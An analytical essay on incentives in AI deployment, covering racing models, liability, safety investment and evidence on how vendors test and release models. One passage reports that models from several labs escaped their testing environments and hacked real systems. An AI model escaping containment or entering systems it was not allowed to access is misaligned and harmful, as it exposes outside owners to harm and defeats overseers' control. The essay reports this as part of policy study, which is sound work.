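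Under some conditions, the vendors might either both rush or both wait, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in such cases to "fear of missing out". The vendors fear losing the market to each other, so they can end up in a race even if every buyer is patient.

Competition can also make firms wait too long. If a rival's launch will reveal whether both systems are safe, each firm would like the other to launch first. For a given head start, as the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the market moves from a race to the bottom to too little early deployment. Once that probability is high enough, neither firm deploys early, whether or not they compete.

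The two-vendor example cannot produce this kind of delay because neither vendor learns from the other's launch. When vendors are all waiting for someone else to experiment, impatient buyers could be useful because they reward whoever goes first.

### Racing when everyone shares the danger

An older group of models describes laboratories racing to build extremely powerful AI, when a disaster would hurt all of them. These models barely include customers, but they show what might make a developer give up precautions to get ahead.

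*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity, or how much a team hates to lose.

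Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. When these effects balance, each team chooses

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, which raises it to 80%. If two teams regard a rival's success as only half as bad as a disaster, they take no risks at all.

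When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster in this race rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors bring more danger. In its model, firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances.

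Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster, however terrible, need not deter every laboratory from deploying. Suppose a laboratory expects to gain 50 by deploying first, with a 30% chance of a disaster in which every laboratory loses 1,000. Deploying is worth 50 − 300 on average. If a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, waiting is worth 0 − 300. Deploying is better by 50, and would be even if the disaster cost each laboratory a million, because the expected loss is the same either way.

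This argument depends on the rival deploying anyway. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms respond to each other and find that a large danger can restrain them. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. When the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

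A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Two level firms that both race therefore see their profits grow at α − β. If they keep pace with safety research instead, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. Pacing is better for both if the hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate, exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β)

For example, if racing makes profits grow by 4% a year and safety research advances at half speed, racing adds two percentage points of growth, which does not justify a hazard above 2% a year. Each firm may still race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium at low hazards, pacing is the only one at high hazards, and either is possible in between.

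Secrecy weakens this restraint. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy because the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to what they learn. Vendors that release new products every few months are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the hazard in that model would destroy the firms themselves. A refund agent that makes mistakes poses no such threat, so its vendor has little reason to hold back for fear of a shared disaster.

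Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November, separates two reasons for racing. A laboratory bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, and it also improves its chance of winning commercial leadership by arriving early. Delay lowers the accumulated hazard by leaving more time for safety research. A competing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if the hazard falls by at least

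Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth, and κ is how strongly winning depends on arriving early. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, π at one half and κ at 0.075, this comes to about 8.3% a month. If a common rule bound all of them to the same pace, they would jointly accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

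Gan applies the model to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Scenario with three laboratories | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
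| Arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Arriving early does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The laboratories' payoffs in this model do not include customers, but a status motive would naturally enter through κ. If buyers rush to buy the newest system because it impresses people, arriving early matters more and κ is larger. The table suggests that a larger κ could change the pace considerably.

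The figures are a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The importance of the commercial contest therefore depends partly on that assumption. It also depends on the order of the calculation. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates.

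### When buyers pay for accidents

Competition can also lead companies to invest more in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies companies that buy access to an AI model to serve their own customers, such as competing travel agencies whose chatbots may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Accidents damage an agency's reputation or bring penalties, so it has a reason to prevent them.

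Both the agencies and the company that provides the model can pay for safety training. Tsoy writes an agency's cost of producing one unit as

a + b/Dᵝ

where D is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the extra cost due to too little safety training, and β is how quickly more data reduces that cost. An agency that pays for its own safety data adds enough to bring D up to

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

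where A is how much its profit rises when its unit cost falls, and λ is the price of the data. If the provider has already supplied that much, the agency adds nothing.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. That makes safety worth more to one agency than to the industry as a whole, since the industry gains nothing when a customer moves from one agency to another. In Tsoy's equations, safety is worth

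(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

times as much to the agency as to the industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five agencies and γ at 0.8, the ratio is about 3.7. If β is 1, each agency then aims for nearly twice as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

More competition can also lead an agency to invest less in safety training, because each additional rival leaves it with fewer sales over which to spread the cost. If there are many agencies, the provider may make up for this, because its safety training serves all of them at once.

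The provider may still invest too little in safety. In the main version of the model, it bears none of the accident costs and gains from safety only by charging higher fees. The agencies would collectively pay for more safety training, but each negotiates its own fee, so the provider does not receive the full value of the safety it adds.

Suppose an agency also wants a chatbot because having one looks modern. If this prestige is a fixed bonus and the agency still pays for every accident, the formula for D does not change, and the agency invests as much in safety as before. But the bonus could lead the agency to adopt a chatbot that it would otherwise have rejected because of the accidents.

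Status would reduce investment if it made buyers discount the cost of accidents. With β at 1, an agency that counts only a quarter of that cost aims for half as much safety data, which doubles the cost of its accidents. Managers who expect little blame for failing alongside everyone else might discount accidents this way.

Tsoy's result does not refute the models of racing vendors, because it mainly concerns competition between companies that use AI, and its main version has only one provider. It also covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. If the results hold, the important question for any market is whether the companies that choose the AI also bear the losses from its mistakes.

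Jagadeesan and colleagues, in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), consider how reputation affects new vendors. An established company risks serious damage to its reputation if its model is unsafe, so it must meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer. Safety and performance pull the model in different directions. With unlimited data, the established company's performance loss is

(√G − √τ)²

where G measures how far the two goals conflict and τ is the largest safety loss the company can afford, up to G. If G is 1 and the established company can afford a safety loss of only 0.04, its performance loss is 0.64. A newcomer that could afford 0.25 and had as much data would have a performance loss of only 0.25. In practice newcomers have less data, but this advantage means they need less of it to compete.

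Concern for reputation therefore restrains the vendors with the most to lose, which leaves room for vendors with less to lose. Buyers may choose a newcomer if they care mainly about what a product can do or how new it is. OpenClaw, which began as one programmer's project, spread quickly despite its creator's warning. Reputation protects customers better if they avoid vendors that have not yet earned one.

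### When early release is too early for society

A release that comes too early for a cautious customer may still benefit society if it reveals problems that laboratory tests could not. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster occurs, some industries that have adopted the new technology cannot go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to start with the industries where harm would be smallest and add the rest gradually.

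Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance has fallen to about 8%. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back to the old one, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

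It can make sense to adopt a better technology more slowly. Faster growth makes the eventual benefits so large that a few years' delay matters little, and a more capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth favours faster adoption.

Companies in this model adopt too quickly because they consider only their own losses. Status would presumably make this problem worse. A company that gains prestige by adopting has another private reason to hurry, but society gains less than the company does, because much of that prestige comes at the expense of companies that now look outdated.

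Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the optimal rate depends on this assumption. In his main model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 40, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Adopting AI everywhere in the first period loses 2 on average (10 − 0.3 × 40), but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If harmful AI can then be withdrawn, the 70% chance of gaining another 10 in the second period is worth 6.3 today (0.7 × 10 × 0.9). Early adoption is therefore worth 4.3 overall (6.3 − 2).

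If nobody can withdraw the AI, the same decision loses 3.8 because society has to bear the lasting damage. Caution can then be the better choice even when harm is unlikely. With a 20% chance of harm, adopting the AI for every use at once is worth 3.8, but starting with two-thirds of uses and expanding only if no harm appears is worth about 4.3.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests find harm before anyone adopts the AI, so a vendor need not release it early to learn about it. Gans suggests that such testing works best when laboratory conditions resemble those in use, and less well when the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. A vendor can test before release whether an agent obeys a spending limit, but would find it much harder to test how two years of relying on the agent affects a company's judgement.

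Whether impatient buyers help or harm society depends partly on how they use the product and whether they disclose its failures. An agent's mistakes do less harm when a company limits it to reversible tasks, and others learn little from those mistakes unless the company publishes them. Buyers who adopt for show have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting a failure would undermine the impression they bought the product to make.

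### Liability and minimum standards

In the two-vendor example, a law requiring both vendors to test would raise each one's earnings from 40 to 50. Vendors in such a market might welcome the law, because either one would earn less if it tested alone. If the law applied to only one of them, that vendor would earn 30 while its rival earned 60.

Gan likewise finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. But if every laboratory had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, although the laboratories would offset part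 of the benefit by racing faster.

A minimum standard can apply to the AI model or to the products that companies build with it. Tsoy finds that neither kind reduces total investment in safety, but that a very strict standard may drive the provider out of the market or lead companies not to use AI. Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce the rules perfectly, which is a strong assumption for AI agents because a regulator may not know which failures to look for.

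Liability works by raising L, the amount a vendor expects to pay for failures. It leaves the vendor to decide how to prevent them, which is an advantage when the vendor knows the product better than the regulator does. In the two-vendor example, testing is the better choice if

L > 100(s − 0.5)

The required penalty rises with the share of impatient buyers, from 20 when the share is 70% to 40 when it is 90%. Since L is an average over all failures, a vendor that pays for only one failure in four must pay four times as much each time. A small vendor may not have that much money, and a penalty it could never pay deters it little more than the threat of bankruptcy already does.

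Making vendors pay for all the harm they cause can also go too far. Choi and colleagues show that a single vendor makes the right choice for society if

harm it does not pay for / harm it pays for = benefit to customers / its own profit

If customers gain twice as much as the vendor does, the vendor should pay for a third of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefit of a success. When vendors compete, this rule is not enough to prevent a race, because each still wants the head start. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct regulation based on risk may then be justified.

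Liability is least convincing as a deterrent to the largest disasters, because there might be no court left to collect damages. Tan argues that it would still deter reckless deployment, because the faults that could cause an existential disaster also cause smaller ones for which courts can punish vendors. This is plausible if the smaller disasters come first and a court can trace them to the vendor. Tan also proposes sharing the winner's prize, which reduces the reward for deploying first and does not require proving who caused a disaster.

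*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI developers with drug makers, who already face a combination of these remedies. Drug makers must test a medicine extensively before they can sell it, they are liable for harm, and patients and insurers prefer treatments that have been proven safe. Most uses of AI require no approval, and customers find it hard to judge whether an AI system is safe. A standard or penalty is most valuable where customers put the least pressure on vendors to make systems safe, either because they cannot judge safety or because they care more about being early.

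Governments can also act on the companies that adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing AI use by the amount of expected damage that adopters ignore. With their illustrative numbers and the slower growth rate, an industry that ignores yearly damage equal to its output would initially pay a tax of about 36% of output. Setting such taxes requires detailed knowledge of each industry. A simpler alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk industries use AI freely and makes high-risk ones wait until AI has a longer record.

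A vendor can release a product to some customers before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory whose new AI model could help both people who repair software and people who attack it. Giving the repairers access first protects users better than releasing the AI model to everyone at once, but the laboratory loses money while the public waits. If impatient buyers made that wait more expensive, the laboratory would have a reason to shorten it.

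## The record of testing, release and failure

Vendors have sometimes released AI models after only days of testing, and have sometimes held models back to their own disadvantage. Either kind of case could be evidence about status-driven adoption, but only if we know whether customers were the reason for the vendor's decision.

### Days of testing instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said the testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

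OpenAI also drew complaints about what it tested. The company had promised to check whether people could misuse its models, for example to develop biological weapons. A thorough check involves training the model further on specialised material to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It had also tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

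OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation partly makes up for shorter testing periods. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. People who manage 1,000 attempts a day would take a month, while an automated system might take an hour. The drop in the number of days therefore exaggerates the decline in testing. But automated tests mostly find failures that someone has thought to look for, and experts still need time to judge whether a model could help to build a weapon. The testers' own complaints are better evidence that testing got worse, though they come from anonymous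 sources at one company.

Comparable figures for 2026 models are hard to find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. This is almost the opposite of the former OpenAI employee's complaint, but both can be right, because testing an intermediate version can miss later changes, and testing the final version comes too late to catch what a model did inside the company during development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself.

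Vendors agreed to more outside testing in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the science of such testing and the evaluators' independence.

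OpenAI was matching a rival's promise to test more, so competition between vendors doesn't always reduce testing. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which suggests it had the government in mind at least as much as its customers.

Testing can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This exposed the owners of those systems to untested products they had never chosen to adopt.

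### Releases a week apart

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly AI models lose customers to newer ones. It uses weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. The paper counts a model version as "frontier" if it was in the most capable tenth of those available at its release.

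A typical frontier model version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Rivals' newer versions took about four-fifths of the share that such versions lost in their first year. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to keep releasing models, whatever their customers' motives. But the marketplace was growing so fast that the typical version still earned about as much after a year as at the start, so a vendor that was slow to release new models there would lose market share sooner than revenue.

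Anthropic had the highest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. It released eight frontier versions in that period, and the median one came a week after a rival's. Rivals released 22 frontier versions in the same period, so if Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, the median gap would have been nearly four weeks. The shorter gap suggests that the dates were connected, as they would be in a race, but eight releases are too few to be confident.

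Even if Anthropic was responding to its rivals, it may not have rushed its tests. No company can train a frontier model in a week, so each model must have been nearly ready when the rival's appeared. Anthropic may have cut the last checks short, or it may have been holding back a model it had already tested. To find out, researchers would need to know whether models released soon after a rival's were tested less than others.

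Zhang and colleagues also model the choice of when to release. Each release has a fixed cost, F, which includes evaluation and safety work. A company waits until its unreleased work is ahead of its current product by some threshold, Δ*. If its capability grows at rate g, the time between releases is

Δ*/g

Suppose the capability of a company's AI grows by one unit a year. If the company releases a new system after each gain of a quarter of a unit, it releases every three months. If more expensive testing leads it to wait for a gain of half a unit, it releases every six months. A company that wants to release often therefore has a reason to keep its tests cheap.

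The researchers then let two companies compete and compared their pace with the pace an imaginary planner would choose, counting both the companies' profits and the benefit to buyers.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases a year by each competing company | Typical wait after a rival's release | Releases a year the planner would choose for each company |
|---|---|---|---|
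| 0.6% | 4 | 2 months | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months | 4 |

The companies release less often than the planner would like, but the planner ignores harm to anyone else. Suppose each release also does harm worth 3.4% of the market's annual revenue. A release that costs the company 0.6% then costs society 4%, and a planner who counted the harm would want four releases a year, which is the pace the companies already choose. If the harm were much greater, they would be releasing too often.

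### Whether buyers switch for novelty

Zhang and colleagues examined 277 applications that use OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that a new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace. A week is too short to learn much about rare failures. But a developer can try a new model on a small part of its work, and the marketplace as a whole took about five and a half weeks to complete half of its shift to a new version.

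A preference for more capable models could explain most of this. In the researchers' model, a version loses share at the rate

θ(1 − s)g

where θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's own share and g is how fast its rivals improve. With their estimates for frontier versions, this predicts a loss of about 94% of a version's share in a year. The measured loss to other products was about 92%.

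This close match doesn't rule out the possibility that buyers choose models partly because they are new. Newer models are usually more capable, and the main estimate of θ doesn't account for a model's age, so a preference for newness would make buyers look more sensitive to capability than they are.

The differences between uses are more informative. In programming, a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks, while in role-play it took about seven months. In translation the share did not measurably decline, and in 2026 versions more than a year old still handled 12% of the work, compared with 0.2% in programming. Programming buyers also responded most to capability. This is some evidence that novelty was not the main attraction, since it should have drawn translators too, but programmers may simply enjoy new tools more.

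Rapid turnover makes it harder for buyers to know how reliable a model is. A company that spends three months measuring a version's errors will finish at about the time the version has lost half its share. The company can keep using that version, which hasn't changed, until the vendor withdraws it. The median time from release to withdrawal was 16 months, so a company that tested first would have about a year of use before it had to test a replacement. Buyers who skip testing may do so to save money rather than to gain status.

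### Vendors that waited

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model.

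CyberScoop reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough. The company also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The OpenRouter data give a rough idea of the cost. A frontier version's share of revenue falls by about 7% a week, so it would lose about a third of that share in six weeks. Anthropic's losses across all its customers would probably be smaller, because buyers on OpenRouter can switch unusually easily.

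The benefit to the public may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction but argues that it doesn't go far enough. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Anthropic had earlier dropped a stronger promise to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Rivalry therefore led Anthropic to give up a binding promise, but the company still chose to wait on a later occasion.

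### Who wanted the delays

Amodei attributes the training delay to Anthropic's own standards and says no security incident prompted it. The company backed this up by moving staff, which is harder to fake than an announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were about to follow.

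Critics may also have had some influence. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public. A company that depends on skilled researchers has a practical reason to respond to such criticism.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how competition for staff can spread good practice. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He says customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but in it recruits are a stronger source of pressure for safety than customers.

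Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the delay. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have responded to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. One morning's share price isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought the claims overblown.

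Governments have caused other delays. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a largely secret US framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. According to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A limited release can therefore reflect political pressure rather than a vendor's caution or its customers' preferences.

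Anthropic's delays show that a vendor can make impatient customers wait. But the company was worried about theft, misuse and models acting without permission, not about how often an agent mishandles an insurance claim. A vendor could be strict about those dangers and still sell an agent that makes many ordinary mistakes. The AI features that large technology companies withdrew within days of launch are more relevant to everyday reliability, and they suggest that companies are much less willing to delay a release to improve it.

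### How much people rely on AI

AI models processed 12 billion tokens of text a week through OpenRouter in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026. Unlike company announcements, these figures measure real use. But they exaggerate the growth in the number of tasks, because each task now takes more tokens. The average coding-agent request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October.

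Programming accounted for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classified by use, finance for 2.5%, legal work for 0.9% and health for 0.8%. This is mildly reassuring, because programmers can catch some mistakes by running the code. However, the data exclude vendors' own consumer apps and large companies with negotiated contracts. Even 0.8% of 164 trillion tokens a week would be about 1.3 trillion for health, and token counts don't show whether anyone checked the answers.

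GoTo, a software company, and Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,250 IT decision-makers and 1,250 other office workers between November 2025 and January 2026. *AI Mistakes Already Impacting Business, Say IT Leaders* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 98% of the decision-makers said their company used AI, and about a quarter said AI mistakes had affected their customers, clients or profits.

This measures how many companies noticed a harmful mistake, not how often AI makes one. Suppose every company has the same chance of a harmful mistake on each task, and a quarter of companies have had at least one such mistake.

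| Tasks each company has given to AI | Error rate that would lead a quarter of companies to have a harmful mistake |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 350 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 35,000 |

The same survey result could come from a system that is too unreliable for many jobs or from one that is better than most employees. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Among the office workers, 70% admitted to misusing AI for sensitive or high-stakes tasks, and half said they relied on it too much. Fewer than half of the IT leaders said their company had a policy on AI. The workers' answers are the survey's best evidence that people rely on AI more than they should, although respondents may have had very different ideas of what counts as misuse. Status is a poor explanation for this misuse, because someone who quietly gives AI a task they think it shouldn't have is more likely trying to save time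 than to impress anyone.

Most companies keep spending on AI despite its mistakes. Nine in ten of the IT leaders wanted their company to maintain or increase its spending. At most one in ten wanted a cut, so at least three-fifths of those who reported harmful mistakes didn't want one. They may have thought the benefits outweighed the harm, since 88% of the office workers said AI had helped them at work. A company worried about its image would also keep spending, but the reported results don't distinguish that motive from a belief that AI is useful.

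### Counting failures

Newspapers collect the most embarrassing AI mistakes. In June 2026, the Irish Times' *We should be getting better at AI by now* pointed to a year of blunders, from cancelled novels to legal fines. In one well-known kind of mistake, lawyers submit court documents that cite cases an AI model has invented.

The number of court documents containing cases invented by AI can rise even if AI's error rate falls. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 court documents one year, and 100 contain invented cases. The next year they use it for 60,000, and 300 contain invented cases. The error rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%, but the courts have three times as many bad documents to deal with. The rate is therefore the better measure of the tool's reliability, while the harm depends on the total.

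These failures are also weak evidence of status-driven adoption. A lawyer gains no prestige from an invented citation and usually doesn't want the court to think about how the document was written. The lawyer has either trusted the tool too much or skipped a check to save time.

Ford is a clearer case of a company relying on AI too early. It installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* that the systems did not work well enough. A Ford vice president said the company had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product.

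Ford seems to have overestimated what AI could do rather than adopted it to look modern, though an executive would find the overestimate easier to admit. Ford rehired veteran engineers, who trained the automated systems and mentored younger workers. The technology improved, and Ford returned to the top of the J.D. Power rankings of vehicle quality.

Some failures disappear as models improve. AI slowed down the developers in METR's first trial, but newer models save developers time. But Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of agents has improved much less than their accuracy, so a buyer who expects a better model next year may be right about its abilities but too optimistic about how consistently it will work.

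### The case that companies are too slow

In Lichtenberg's article, Ryan McManus, who advises boards and executives on AI, argues that most American companies should adopt the technology faster. He attributes the slow pace partly to a shortage of people who understand AI and partly to caution or self-protection by executives. He argues that these executives' competitors won't wait.

The article reports that 65% of public company directors in one survey named AI as the top issue on their board's agenda. Yet only 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed that their board oversees AI, and only 29% of leaders said their board had the right expertise to advise on adopting it.

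These figures show that many boards are unprepared, but not that the companies are using too little AI. A board that doesn't understand AI could miss a good opportunity or approve a bad project. Ford, which the article uses as an example, got into trouble by moving too fast. McManus also sells advice to companies that want to adopt AI.

GoTo's survey offers more direct evidence of missed benefits, estimating that employees spend 2.6 hours a day on tasks AI could handle and that companies could gain up to $2.9 trillion by using AI fully. But GoTo is a software company, and the time AI could save depends on how long people need to check its work.

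Almog's experiment supports the argument better, because the freelancers often rejected good AI advice even when nobody was watching, and they rejected it more often when they were being observed.

Companies can also be too slow with some tasks and too fast with others. Using AI for a task is worthwhile if

v > pc

where v is what it saves each time, p is the chance of a mistake and c is what a mistake costs. Suppose AI saves $5 on each internal summary, gets 5% of them wrong, and a bad summary costs $20 to put right. The expected cost of mistakes is $1, so a company that bans such summaries loses $4 each time. Now suppose AI also saves $5 on each refund decision and gets only 1% wrong, but a mistake costs $1,000. The expected cost is then $10, and the company loses $5 each time it uses AI.

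A company that bans AI from both summaries and refunds is too cautious about summaries, while one that allows it for both is too careless about refunds. National adoption figures can't distinguish between these companies. A status motive would probably push a company towards the use outsiders notice most, which may be the one where mistakes are expensive.

### Separating buyers' status from vendors' rivalry

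Most of the evidence on testing and release concerns competition between vendors. This competition could affect the public in the same way as impatient buyers would, but the remedy would be different. Persuading customers to care less about appearances would not slow a vendor that is racing to hire researchers or gain a technical lead.

| Observation | Most direct explanation | Evidence of a status motive among buyers? |
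|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave testers only days with o3 | It wanted to keep pace with other vendors | None, unless customers would have left for reasons of image |
| Anthropic's models often appeared soon after a rival's | Competition for the technical lead, or chance | None |
| Developers on OpenRouter quickly switched to new models | Newer models were more capable | Weak; some may have wanted novelty |
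| Anthropic delayed training and releases | Its own standards, and possibly critics and recruits | None, but it shows that a vendor can make impatient buyers wait |
| OpenAI agreed to more outside testing | A rival's pledge and the White House Accord | None |
| OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | None |
| Workers used AI for tasks they thought unsuitable | Convenience and weak rules | Very little, since they had no obvious audience |
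| Companies kept spending after harmful mistakes | They expected the benefits to be greater | Possible, but usefulness explains it as well |

Researchers could run a better test with OpenRouter's data by comparing applications that advertise which AI model they use with similar ones that don't show it, to see how quickly each group switches to a new model that is no more capable than the old one. If the applications that advertise their model switched sooner, their developers would probably be responding to how the model looks to customers. If they also switched before anyone had published results on the new model's reliability, that would link concern for image to early adoption. Researchers would then need to check whether vendors with more of these developers as customers spent less time on testing.
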